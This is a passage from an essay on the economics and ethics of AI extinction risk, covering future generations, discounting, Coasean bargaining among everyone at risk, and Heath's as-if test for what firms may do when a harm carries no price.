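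Few people would conclude that the laboratory has done her descendants and neighbours no wrong, and there are two good arguments against that conclusion. One is that many decisions recur. A laboratory that keeps a model in service decides every year whether to go on. The people at risk in 2060 will already exist whatever the laboratory decides that year, so leaving a dangerous model running harms them in the ordinary way. The non-identity problem is serious mainly for acts that nobody can reverse later, such as publishing a model's weights.

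The other approach is to compare outcomes without identifying a particular victim. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is the worse outcome, even if they are different people. An economist can then measure the damage by comparing the lives of the people who live in 2200 with the lives of those who would otherwise have lived then. The result resembles an ordinary external cost, except that nobody could identify a person who was made worse off.

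### Lives that never happen

Parfit's proposal doesn't help with extinction, because the number of people falls to zero. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but never being born is not a misfortune for anyone. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, so the loss from extinction also includes the value of every good life that would have followed.

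Person-affecting views fit many everyday judgements. For example, a couple who decide against a third child have not wronged that child. But suppose a couple know that any child they conceive would live for a year in agony. Nearly everyone thinks they have a strong reason not to conceive, and the reason seems to be the suffering of a child who doesn't exist. If possible misery counts against creating someone, it is hard to explain why possible happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

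The total view also has a problem. It ranks a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, above ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each. The first group's total wellbeing is 1,000 billion, and the second's is 800 billion. Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion, and most philosophers who accept some version of the total view have tried to avoid it.

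The estimated harm of extinction depends heavily on which of these views is used. The laboratory's release raises the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million, which is about 8,200 expected deaths among people now alive. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years with 130 million births a year, or 1.3 trillion more people. On a person-affecting view, the harm is only the 8,200 expected deaths, but on the total view it also includes an expected loss of 1.3 million future lives, about 160 times as many.

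Howarth (2011), in *Intergenerational Justice*, describes an intermediate position held by "presentists", who think that future people should enter climate policy through the concern that living people have for their children and grandchildren. The nurse may want to have great-grandchildren, and a laboratory that puts her family line at risk imposes a loss on her. On this view, extinction has an external cost to living people beyond the deaths themselves, and its size depends on how much they care about their descendants.

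### Pareto efficiency when the number of people varies

Pareto efficiency doesn't require adding up wellbeing, but economists can't use it to avoid the philosophical questions when outcomes contain different people. The Pareto test compares each person's wellbeing across outcomes, and some people exist in only one of them. Golosov and colleagues give a simple case in which either one person consumes two units of a good or two people consume one unit each. The first person prefers the first outcome. The second person has a level of wellbeing only in the second outcome, so the test can't establish whether she is better or worse off.

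Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) proposed two repairs in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*. (This is Larry Jones, not Chad Jones.) I(z) denotes the set of people ever born in outcome z, and uᵢ(z) is person i's wellbeing in that outcome.

- *A-efficiency*, where A stands for alive, compares only people born in both outcomes. Outcome z′ improves on z if uᵢ(z′) ≥ uᵢ(z) for everybody in both I(z) and I(z′), and the inequality is strict for at least one of them.
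- *P-efficiency*, where P stands for population, compares all potential people, born or not. This requires a number for the wellbeing of somebody who is never born.

Under either definition, an outcome is efficient if no feasible outcome improves on it. Golosov and colleagues leave open which definition is right and what level of utility to assign to people who are never born.

Suppose a world has two living people, Ruth and Sam, and one possible child, Tess. Without a certain machine, each of the three has a life worth 10. A person who is never born gets a score of 0. The machine could end humanity in several ways.

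| Outcome | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Compared with no machine, on A | Compared with no machine, on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | 10 | 10 | | |
| The machine kills Ruth and Sam early | 4 | 4 | Never born | Worse | Worse |
| Ruth and Sam grow richer, and nobody is born again | 12 | 12 | Never born | Better | Neither better nor worse |
| Ruth and Sam are unaffected, and nobody is born again | 10 | 10 | Never born | Neither better nor worse | Worse |

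The two repairs give the same result for a violent extinction, since the living lose by it, but different results for a comfortable one. On A, only Ruth and Sam count, so the third row is the only efficient outcome in the table, and it would be inefficient not to end humanity. On P, Tess also counts, and she falls from 10 to 0, so not having the machine is efficient too. But having it is still efficient, because Ruth and Sam would lose by giving it up.

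The results change if Ruth and Sam care about having a child. Suppose Tess accounts for 3 of the 10 points each of them has without the machine. With the machine they would each have 12 − 3 = 9, and even A would reject it. The results also change if Tess's life would be bad, say with a score of −1. Never being born would then be better for her, and P would favour the machine as well.

A real release would be a gamble. Suppose the machine gives all three people 12 if it works and produces the violent extinction if it fails. Ruth and Sam each have an expected score above 10 as long as the chance of failure is below 25 percent. Tess has not lived any years yet, so her expected score drops below 10 once that chance passes about 17 percent. Between those two figures, the machine passes a test that counts only Ruth and Sam but does not pass one that also counts Tess.

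Each repair has a side effect. Under P, if every life is better than never being born and the unborn don't care what happens to others, an outcome that leaves someone out can never improve on one that includes her. Golosov and colleagues prove this by noting that the missing person always gets a lower score by never being born. For example, a couple's choice to have two children instead of three can't count as an improvement, however much happier it makes the couple and their two children.

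Under A-efficiency, the comparisons can run in a circle. Suppose Ruth will have two of three possible children and is equally happy with any pair. In the first outcome Tess has 8 and Una has 6. In the second Una has 8 and Vic has 6. In the third Vic has 8 and Tess has 6. Una is the only child who exists in both the first and second outcomes, and she is better off in the second. Likewise, Vic is better off in the third outcome than in the second, and Tess is better off in the first than in the third. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is efficient. Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that A-efficient outcomes may not exist for this reason, though such cases are rare.

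Their model also avoids the non-identity problem, because it labels people by their place in the family. For example, (1, 2, 1) is the first child of the second child of person 1. The nurse's second child is then the same person whenever she conceives and whoever the father is. This assumption amounts to Parfit's second way out, and they don't argue for it.

With these definitions in place, a version of the first welfare theorem holds even though people choose how many children to have. It assumes that each family decides well on behalf of its members and that no family's actions have unpriced effects on another family. If a family has few children or none, nobody outside it has grounds for complaint. A laboratory that causes human extinction ends every family's line, which is the kind of unpriced effect the theorem excludes.

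The theorem also fails when there is pollution, and the standard tax doesn't fully fix the problem. In a supplement to their paper, Golosov and colleagues study a two-period economy in which the children's output makes everybody ill. A tax on output equal to the marginal damage leads each child to produce the right amount given the number of children, but parents still have too many children because each extra child adds pollution that harms other people's children. Reaching the A-efficient outcome therefore also requires a tax on births. Under P-efficiency, many larger family sizes are also efficient, and reaching the largest may require a subsidy for births. Two economists who agree on the facts about the pollution could therefore recommend opposite policies on births because they disagree about whether the unborn count.

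### Leigh's intergenerational externality

The first of the five forces in Andrew Leigh's lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, is an intergenerational externality. People not yet born can't pay, vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests affect present decisions only through the values of people now alive.

Leigh says this externality arises only if we give moral weight to the wellbeing of future generations, and he ties it to the total view. He admits that the view has difficulties but finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value, given how often people talk about being good ancestors. On a strict person-affecting view, most of his first force disappears. It still applies to children who would be born before the catastrophe and die in it, and to people who would inherit a damaged world.

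His description fits preventing extinction better than causing it. If the living prevent an extinction, billions of people will later exist who may be glad of it, and they will have received what looks like a benefit they did not pay for. If the living fail, nobody will exist to have missed that benefit. Parfit thought it coherent to hold that being brought into existence can benefit a person even though never existing would not have harmed her. On that view, effort to prevent extinction has external benefits for future people, but extinction has no external cost for them. A subsidy for safety research would then be easier to justify on their behalf than a tax on dangerous activity.

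Leigh measures what extinction would destroy with a standard formula from growth economics:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here W is total welfare, E is the average over possible outcomes, u(cₜ) is the wellbeing that consumption provides at time t, and ρ is the discount rate. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. An ordinary disaster lowers cₜ for a while, whereas extinction makes every later term zero. Those zeros count as a loss whether or not the people who would have lived then are already alive. Anyone who uses the formula over a long horizon therefore rejects the strict person-affecting view, perhaps without realizing it.

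### Discounting

Even when an analysis counts future people, the discount rate can reduce their weight to almost nothing. Economists commonly discount future money at 3 to 5 percent a year, with good reason, because a dollar invested today will be worth more later and because an extra dollar will benefit people less if they are richer. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later. Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now. The actual number is about 39 billion, which is 1.05 to the power of 500.

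One reason for a discount rate above zero still applies to lives. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending from an unrelated cause, a person who would be born in 500 years has only about a 61 percent chance of existing, and a discount rate of 0.1 percent reflects this. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used that rate for this reason.

To see the effect on the laboratory's bill, suppose 130 million people would be born every year forever if humanity survived. At a discount rate of ρ, these births are worth 130 million/ρ present lives. Each life is valued as before, at a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

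| Treatment of people not yet born | Their weight, in present lives | External cost of the release, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | $8.2 billion |
| Counted, discounted at 5 percent | 2.6 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Counted, discounted at 1 percent | 13 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Counted, discounted at 0.1 percent | 130 billion | $138 billion |

Someone who holds the total view but discounts lives at 5 percent gets nearly the same cost as someone who ignores the unborn. At 0.1 percent, the unborn make up 94 percent of the cost. The six months of testing, at $2 billion, is worth paying for in every row of the table, while a $50 billion precaution would be worth it only in the last row.

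### The case from the living alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without counting harms to future people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. By these estimates, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

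"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, it claims, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, the highest rate that US regulators apply, cuts this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost, though the same rate would reduce a benefit 500 years away to almost nothing. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people who are already alive, so their share of the discounted benefit would be $517 billion, which also exceeds the cost.

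The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The measures would still break even on the benefits to living Americans if the true reduction were 0.077 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, because most of the money would go to defence against pandemics. The calculation supports spending to prevent catastrophes generally, but it can't establish how much danger an AI company imposes.

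Shulman and Thornley leave out the distant future partly for political reasons. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by the living would be worth a tiny cut in the risk. Governments would have to cut pensions and medical care, and pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as these policies would.

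That last claim is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. Living people lose little if a government stockpiles protective equipment, so their interests align with those of future people. Slowing down AI, however, might deprive living people of cures for diseases that will kill them. This is why Chad Jones, who gave no weight to future people, could find large risks of extinction acceptable in exchange for cures. People who would be born in 2150 gain almost nothing from getting those cures ten years sooner, and would never live if humanity went extinct before then.

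An AI company that risks a catastrophe imposes a large externality even without counting people who do not yet exist, because nearly all the living people killed would be outside the company.

### Heath on cooperation between generations

Heath's rules forbid firms to profit by shifting costs onto others, so his theory must also specify who counts as others. He works in the tradition of John Rawls, who described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. In a summary of his position on ScienceGate, Heath accepts that principles of justice can't apply where mutually advantageous cooperation is impossible. Some of Rawls's critics concluded that such a theory leaves out later generations, because they can do nothing for people who died before they were born.

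Heath replied in "The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation" (2013) that cooperation can be indirect, since a person may receive a benefit from one party and pass it on to another. His example was the pay-as-you-go pension, in which today's workers support today's pensioners and expect the next generation of workers to support them. If one generation refuses to pay, the next can refuse to support it. Each generation therefore has a selfish reason to keep cooperating, and the arrangement connects people who will never meet.

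In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) separates three kinds of cooperation in a pension and concludes that only one of them, retirement itself, connects generations. The other two, pooling the risk of living unexpectedly long and pooling the risk of retiring when share prices are low, take place among people of about the same age. Retirement connects generations even for someone who saves privately, because her savings are claims on goods that younger people will have to produce. This is as true of shares in an AI company as of a state pension. A 30-year-old engineer at an AI laboratory who lives to 90 will depend on workers born in the 2040s and 2050s.

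This brings in the second group, people who will exist. They are partners in the scheme, so a firm that leaves them a ruined world has taken something from partners. But being partners protects them only weakly. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius argued in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) that an earlier version of Heath's model doesn't rule out policies that use up resources or treat later generations unfairly. Suppose each generation gets 6 if everybody cooperates and 3 if nobody does. An early generation that squanders resources might leave all its successors with 4. They would be badly treated, but cooperating would still be in their interest because 4 is better than 3.

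If people knew that extinction was coming, the chain would unravel. The last generation would gain nothing by supporting its elders, because nobody would come after to support it. The generation before could foresee this and would have no selfish reason to support its own elders either, and so on back to the present. A mere chance of extinction weakens the arrangement more gradually. If a worker gives up 1 now and expects 2 in old age, the exchange is worth making only while the chance that nobody will be there to provide the 2 is below one half. In Heath's model, the living therefore have another reason to object to extinction risk, but people who would never be born have no claim of their own, since they neither contribute to the scheme nor receive anything from it.

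Writers on business ethics have run into the same difficulty. According to Esade's *Why firms are unable to think about future generations*, Daniel Arenas, who teaches at the business school, sees serious doubts about whether future generations can be stakeholders of firms. He recommends that companies focus on the next generations instead. That advice covers the nurse's son and children born in the next few decades, who would die in most of the extinctions people fear from AI.

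Heath's rule about minimizing externalities rests on Pareto efficiency as well as on cooperation. Whether people who would never be born count as third parties then depends on which revised version of Pareto efficiency a manager adopts. The A version excludes them, while the P version includes them but also implies that a company selling contraceptives imposes a cost on a third party whenever it prevents a birth. A defender of the total view would reply that preventing one birth, unlike extinction, leaves the rest of humanity's future in place.

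## Could everyone at risk bargain with the firms?

People who don't exist yet can't make deals, but everyone alive today could in principle negotiate with an AI laboratory, just as the neighbour could pay the nail factory not to make its last crate. Such a Coasean bargain would make the laboratory count the danger among its costs, because it would either have to pay people to accept the danger or turn down their payment to reduce it. The government would then not need to estimate the right tax.

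The idea comes from Coase's 1960 article, though Coase didn't present it as a theorem. His colleague George Stigler named it the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. According to Stigler, twenty Chicago economists began an evening's debate disagreeing with Coase and ended it agreeing with him. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) reports that nobody took a vote that evening, and that economists have since stated the theorem in dozens of ways, many inconsistent with one another.

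### Two parties and a fence

Medema offers a version that holds as a matter of logic. If people are rational and deals cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. They will also reach the same efficient outcome in every case if an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and if nobody is too poor to back a strong preference with money. For practical purposes, the theorem has four conditions:

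- the law makes clear who holds the right, and the holder can sell it;
- finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the deal cost nothing;
- each side knows what the deal is worth to the other;
- what people would pay or accept doesn't depend much on their wealth.

Coase used a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops.

| Steers in the herd | Crops destroyed | Added by the last steer |
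|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the pasture feeds four steers and each earns the cattle-raiser $2.50. If he has to pay for the crops they destroy, he keeps two, because a third would cost him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, he starts with four. The farmer could then put up a fence for $9 a year or pay the cattle-raiser to cut the herd to two. Two steers would still do $3 of damage, so the farmer would offer up to $6, and the cattle-raiser would lose only $5 by agreeing. They might settle on $5.50. The farmer wouldn't pay enough to remove the second steer as well, because it does $2 of damage and earns the cattle-raiser $2.50.

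The herd ends up at two under either legal rule, but the farmer loses nothing under the first and $8.50 under the second.

### Who holds the right

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model that would raise the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If people have a right to be free of that risk, the laboratory must buy their consent. At the values used earlier, Americans would want at least $10,000 each and people elsewhere an average of $1,000, so the laboratory would owe Americans $3.4 trillion and everyone else $7.9 trillion, or $11.3 trillion in total. A laboratory that expected to earn $15 trillion from the release could pay everyone and keep $3.7 trillion. One that expected to earn $8 trillion could not pay everyone and would have to give up the release.

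But companies currently don't need the consent of the people they endanger, so in effect the right belongs to the laboratory. Those people would have to pay it at least $8 trillion to hold back. Americans might be able to raise their $3.4 trillion, but someone living on $3 a day has only about $1,100 a year. She might pay $1 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk but be unable to raise $1,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times larger. If people outside the United States could raise an average of $200 each, everyone together would have about $5 trillion to offer.

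| Who holds the right | What a deal would take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The people at risk | The laboratory pays $11.3 trillion, and the release is worth $8 trillion | No release |
| The laboratory | The people pay $8 trillion, and they can raise $5 trillion | Release |

Both results are Pareto efficient, because in neither case can one side make an offer that the other would accept. The parties and the danger are the same in both cases, so the law alone decides whether the release goes ahead. Poverty doesn't always have this effect. A farmer without the cash to buy out a polluter could borrow it and repay the loan from his larger harvest, but being safer wouldn't give the nurse in Accra money to repay a loan. Medema cites Shavell's view that it hardly matters who holds a legal right at first if the right is worth little compared with what the parties own. That condition doesn't hold here,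 because most people's lives are worth far more to them than anything they own.

Paying one laboratory to stop also encourages others to seek payment. Coase recognised that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but thought this wouldn't change the final arrangement. That is plausible for one cattle-raiser. But if a laboratory collected $8 trillion for holding back a model, every rival that could build a similar one would expect the same, and people with no plans to build one might start.

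### A single refusal

If everyone at risk has the right to refuse the release, one refusal is enough to block it. If one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,200 refusals. Even if each person had only an independent one-in-8.2-billion chance of refusing, there would be a 63 percent chance that somebody did.

Some people would hold out for more money. Suppose everyone but one has agreed to share the $11.3 trillion, and the release is worth $15 trillion. The last person could demand nearly all of the remaining $3.7 trillion. Everyone would therefore want to be last, so few would sign early.

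Others would refuse because they think it wrong to gamble with their children's lives at any price. No payment would leave them as well off as before, so calling off the release is an efficient result rather than a failure of bargaining. But a laboratory can't tell these people from the ones who are holding out for more.

### Free riders

If the laboratory has the right to impose the risk, one person's refusal can't block a deal, but it is hard to get people to pay. In the earlier example of a smaller danger, six months of testing would remove a one-in-a-million risk for $2 billion. If removing that risk is worth a dollar to each person, two billion people could pay for the tests, but all 8.2 billion would benefit whether or not they paid.

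Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a bargain is voluntary only if people can stay out of it. In their model, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without transaction costs. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one.

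For example, suppose a factory's smoke affects ten households. Clean air is worth £10 to each, and the factory wants £60 to stop its smoke. If eight households meet to split the bill, each pays £7.50 and gains £2.50. But any one of them would gain the full £10 by staying at home, because the other seven could still afford the deal. Households therefore drop out until six remain. These six pay £10 each and gain nothing. If one of them left, the deal would collapse and it would still gain nothing, so each may as well stay. But if attending costs even a penny, each of the six is better off at home and the smoke continues.

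Had the factory asked for £55, the six would have kept 83p each, and a penny wouldn't have put them off. The amount left for each person shrinks as the group grows. The smallest group that could pay for the laboratory's tests is about two billion people. Whatever the exact price, they would have less than a dollar left to share. That is less than a two-billionth of a dollar each, which wouldn't make up for the effort of reading one sentence about the deal.

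Bargaining can fail even when people who don't pay can be excluded. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples of shared facilities where the only outcome is inefficient even though making deals costs nothing. This happens because some people do better by skipping the negotiation and buying access afterwards. Protection from extinction is even harder to fund, because people who skip the negotiation are protected without ever having to buy access.

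Bargaining also takes preparation. Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, study the time and money each side must spend before talks can begin. A person who would have to spend a day learning about AI risk to gain a few dollars won't bother. The laboratory could offer to pay her for the day, but they would first have to negotiate that payment, which would also take preparation.

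### People who hide their price

Bargaining is harder when only the nurse knows how much the risk matters to her. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) analyzes decisions that everyone must approve, where each person's valuation is private and independent of everyone else's. As the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile project falls toward zero, even in some cases where everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

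Suppose half of humanity doesn't mind a certain risk, the other half wants $1,000 each to accept it, and the release would earn the laboratory $700 for every person alive. The average harm is $500 per person, less than the laboratory would earn, so the release is efficient. But the laboratory can't tell who minds. If it pays only the people who say they do, everybody will say so, and it can't afford $1,000 each. In a group of three, lying would be risky because one more claim might make the deal unaffordable, but among 8.2 billion people one more claim makes no difference, so each person can lie without that risk.

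The bias reverses when the laboratory holds the right. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that people who must pay a polluter to stop will understate how much they mind, hoping others will pay more. Bargaining in a large group therefore tends to leave the initial legal rights in place, whether or not that is efficient.

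Neeman proposes splitting the right to pollute. A factory may pollute up to a certain level without permission, must pay the residents to go above it, and can expect them to pay for going below it. Since a resident might end up either paying for less pollution or being paid to accept more, they have no clear reason to overstate or understate the harm. If the level is suitable, a mediator can help the parties reach the efficient outcome voluntarily. If no suitable level exists, an arbitrator can reach that outcome with slight coercion. A government could similarly allow each laboratory a small amount of risk and make it pay for more. But the mediator has to know how people's valuations are distributed, and the scheme suits hours of use better than an irreversible release.

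Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, disputes the assumption that people's valuations are independent. When scientists found that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, many people changed their minds about the factories that emitted them, and an AI accident would probably have a similar effect. If opinions move together, someone who doesn't mind will think it very unlikely that everybody else does. A mediator can therefore pay people who say they mind only if everyone says so. Those who don't mind then have little to gain by lying, and large groups can reach the efficient outcome.

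The problem is the size of the payments. Suppose the share of people who mind is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and the figures are still $1,000 and $700. With 8.2 billion people, Pesendorfer's formula gives each person about $2 trillion if everyone says they mind, and nothing otherwise. This compensates them on average, but nobody could pay it. Pesendorfer also considers a version in which the mediator can't run a deficit, and in that version a large group has some chance of approving the project.

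### Agreements that come undone

Three parties with full information may also fail to settle. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave the example of two factories, A and B, that pollute the surroundings of a laundry, C, and aren't liable for the damage.

| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A $3,000, B $8,000, C $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
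| All three, with A and B closed | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for C to pay A and B to close. But a lasting deal must give each pair of firms at least what it could earn by breaking away. Those amounts add up to $82,000 across the three pairs. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the three firms together would need half that, $41,000, but they have only $40,000. However they divide it, some pair can do better by leaving, so the firms could keep making and breaking deals indefinitely.

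Coase accepted the arithmetic in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, and worked out where the endless dealing would lead. If the firms split every gain equally, A, B and C would average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. Each could get more from a deal to close A and B, so they would sign a contract with penalties. A and B might owe $10,000 for reopening, and C might owe $20,000 to a firm it abandoned.

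This reply is convincing for firms under one legal system. If A and B were AI laboratories in rival countries and C were everyone they endangered, it isn't clear which court would collect the penalties. The instability also depends on who holds the right. If the laundry had a right to clean air, it could operate alone, earn the full $40,000 and ignore offers from either factory.

### Different beliefs about the odds

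So far this section has assumed that everyone agrees the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. An American who believes that wants about $10,000 in compensation, but her neighbour, who thinks the added risk is one in a million, wants $10. Someone who has $2 million to spend over her life and thinks the release adds 10 percentage points wants $2.5 million. If the laboratory shares the neighbour's estimate, it will see the other demands as extortion.

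Disagreement about a risk can make a deal easier. A builder who is sure his wall will stand can promise his worried neighbour a large sum if it falls, which seems cheap to him and valuable to her. An AI laboratory can't make such a promise about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. It could promise to pay if its model failed a later safety test, or if independent experts raised their estimate of the danger, but this would reassure people only if they trusted the test or the experts.

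### What costless bargaining would leave

Whether an ideal market removes these obstacles depends on what counts as a transaction cost. Medema describes a narrow meaning, roughly the time and paperwork of making a deal, and a broad one that covers every friction, including ignorance. The theorem is false under the narrow meaning, since people can still bluff and free-ride, and close to true by definition under the broad one.

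| Obstacle | If meetings and paperwork are free | If there is no friction of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching 8.2 billion people | Removed | Removed |
| Holding out for more money | Remains | Removed |
| Free riding | Remains | Removed |
| Hidden prices | Remains | Removed |
| Agreements that come undone | Remains | Removed |
| Different beliefs about the odds | Remains | Removed, along with the risk |
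| Sincere refusal | Remains | Remains |
| People too poor to pay | Remains | Remains |
| People who might never be born | Remains | Remains |

Under the broad meaning, there would be no AI risk to bargain over, because if nobody lacked information, everyone would already know whether a given release would kill them. A laboratory would not want to release a model it knew would kill its own staff, and it would not need permission to release one that everyone knew was safe.

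Some defenders of the theorem think it can handle future generations too. They argue that without friction, people would settle every deal instantly, so prices would already reflect the interests of later generations. Coase remarked that in such a world one could experience eternity in a split second. This argument might work for people who will exist whatever happens, but it is hard to see how it could include people whose existence depends on the deal.

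### Bargaining by AI agents

Technology may soon make deals much cheaper. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. (He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) The parents of a child with asthma could have their agent quote a high price for diesel lorries on their street, without revealing why. A delivery lorry's agent would see only the price, and would either pay the residents or take another route. Ten thousand neighbours could form a coalition in a moment and quote a single price for a factory's emissions.

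Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also argue, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), that agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets, and examine how consumers and companies would use these agents. Obadia (2026) writes in a research plan for the British government's funding agency ARIA that AI is "collapsing" these costs.

If an agent could negotiate for one cent per person, contacting everyone on Earth would cost $82 million, a trivial sum compared with the $11.3 trillion at stake. That would remove the first obstacle in the table. Free riding would remain, because an agent acting in its owner's interest would see that the tests go ahead without her dollar and would keep her out of the deal. A cent is also 20 million times the most that anyone in the smallest paying group could gain.

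One of Krier's answers to holdouts is a bargaining club for homeowners who face a new building. Each owner privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer at a common price. He thinks an owner wouldn't gain by overstating her minimum, because that might kill the deal and wouldn't raise her own payment. But a price that satisfies everyone has to be at least as high as the highest entry, so the owner who made that entry does raise her own payment by overstating. At a lower price, the club would be overruling the members who had asked for more.

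Krier's other answer is to tax people on the price they name, so that a person who claims $10 million for her house to block a project pays tax on $10 million. If this tax applied to extinction risk at 5 percent a year, an American who named $10,000 would pay $500 a year. The nurse would pay $50 for naming $1,000, and if she couldn't afford that, she would have to understate how much the danger mattered to her.

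In a reply on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, one reader worried that people with better agents, mostly the rich, could deceive others or bribe whoever enforces the deals. Another pointed out that some friction is useful. AI has made it so easy to send employers tailored job applications that finding the right candidate may have become harder. Likewise, a demand for compensation would reveal little if agents could file one for everybody without effort or expense.

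For extinction risk, a more basic problem is whether people could trust their agents, which would probably run on models from the same few companies whose risks they were pricing. Krier relies on competition to drive out disloyal agents. This may work when a user can see that she overpaid for a flight, but it is less likely to work when she can't tell for decades, if ever, whether she accepted too little money for the risk.

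Krier leaves catastrophic dangers to the state rather than to his system of bargaining. He writes that a terrorist with a pathogen is not a market participant, and that a discovery which let one person threaten civilisation would not be "an externality to be bargained over". This reasoning fits terrorists better than laboratories, which have customers and assets to bargain with. A state that followed it would still have to decide how large a laboratory's risk must be before the state prohibits it instead of leaving it to bargaining.

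### Votes and governments

A majority vote would prevent a single refusal from blocking the release. But a vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. If 60 percent of people would each gain $500 from a release and 40 percent would each lose $2,000, the release would win the vote, although the total losses are more than twice the total gains. The losers would get nothing unless the winners also agreed to compensate them. Anyone who refused on principle would still be exposed to the danger, so the release wouldn't be a Pareto improvement, and its justification would have to come from the authority of the vote.

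A government can also make people pay, and Dixit and Olson propose some kind of coercion as the remedy. Coase called the government a kind of super-firm, because it can order things that private parties would have to negotiate. He warned that it is fallible, is open to political pressure and faces no competition, and that doing nothing is often cheaper. But he thought regulation was particularly likely to help where a nuisance affects many people.

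The $2 billion of testing would cost each American less than $6 in tax and remove a one-in-a-million risk, which is worth $10 to each of them at the usual value of life. The US government could therefore order the tests for the sake of its own citizens. Ghana's government could justify spending only $35 million, because the tests are worth about a dollar to each of its roughly 35 million people, so the nurse's safety would depend on a government she can't vote for. If the tests cost $5 billion, that would be more than the $3.4 billion they are worth to Americans, but less than the $11.3 billion they are worth to the world.

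Governments could share the cost more easily than individuals because there are so few of them. Suppose ten blocs of countries each valued the tests at $1.13 billion. Five of them could pay the $5 billion and still have $130 million each to spare, so the ordinary expense of diplomacy wouldn't stop them from negotiating. The other five would get the protection free. The five that paid would also have to make sure the laboratory didn't move to one of the others and skip the tests.

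## What the ideal market would let a firm do

No government yet charges AI laboratories for the extinction risk they create, no insurer covers it, and eight billion people can't negotiate a price with the laboratories. Each laboratory therefore decides for itself whether to release a dangerous model. Heath's as-if test is meant for firms in this position. It allows a firm only the strategies that would survive in a perfectly competitive market.

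The test determined the right number of crates for the nail factory, but not whether its owner owed his neighbour the £5 for washing. For a laboratory that endangers everyone, the same question could involve billions of dollars, and the answer affects whether the release may go ahead.

### Three readings of the as-if test

The test has at least three readings when the harm is a risk of extinction.

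- On the full-price reading, the laboratory acts as if it had to pay everyone for the risk. It releases the model only if it would still gain after paying, but it doesn't actually pay.
- On the agreement reading, it does only what everyone at risk would have agreed to.
- On the clean-profit reading, it refuses any profit that exists only because the risk has no price.

The three readings would be equivalent in Arrow's ideal economy. A laboratory that had bought the consent of the nurse in Accra would have paid in full and have her agreement, and none of its profit would come from an unpriced harm. The readings differ only because nobody collects that payment in the real world.

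Heath's writing gives some support to each reading. *How (Not) to Connect Ethics and Economics* (Safarlou 2021) quotes him as saying that a polluting company is "essentially profiting from a market imperfection", which fits the clean-profit reading. But he also accepts that there would be no economy without some pollution, which fits the full-price reading. *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* (Mejia and Mass 2024) reports that his updated list of firms' obligations includes refraining from producing negative externalities, or at least minimizing them, which fits both. The agreement reading fits his defence of markets as a way to make some people better off at nobody's expense.

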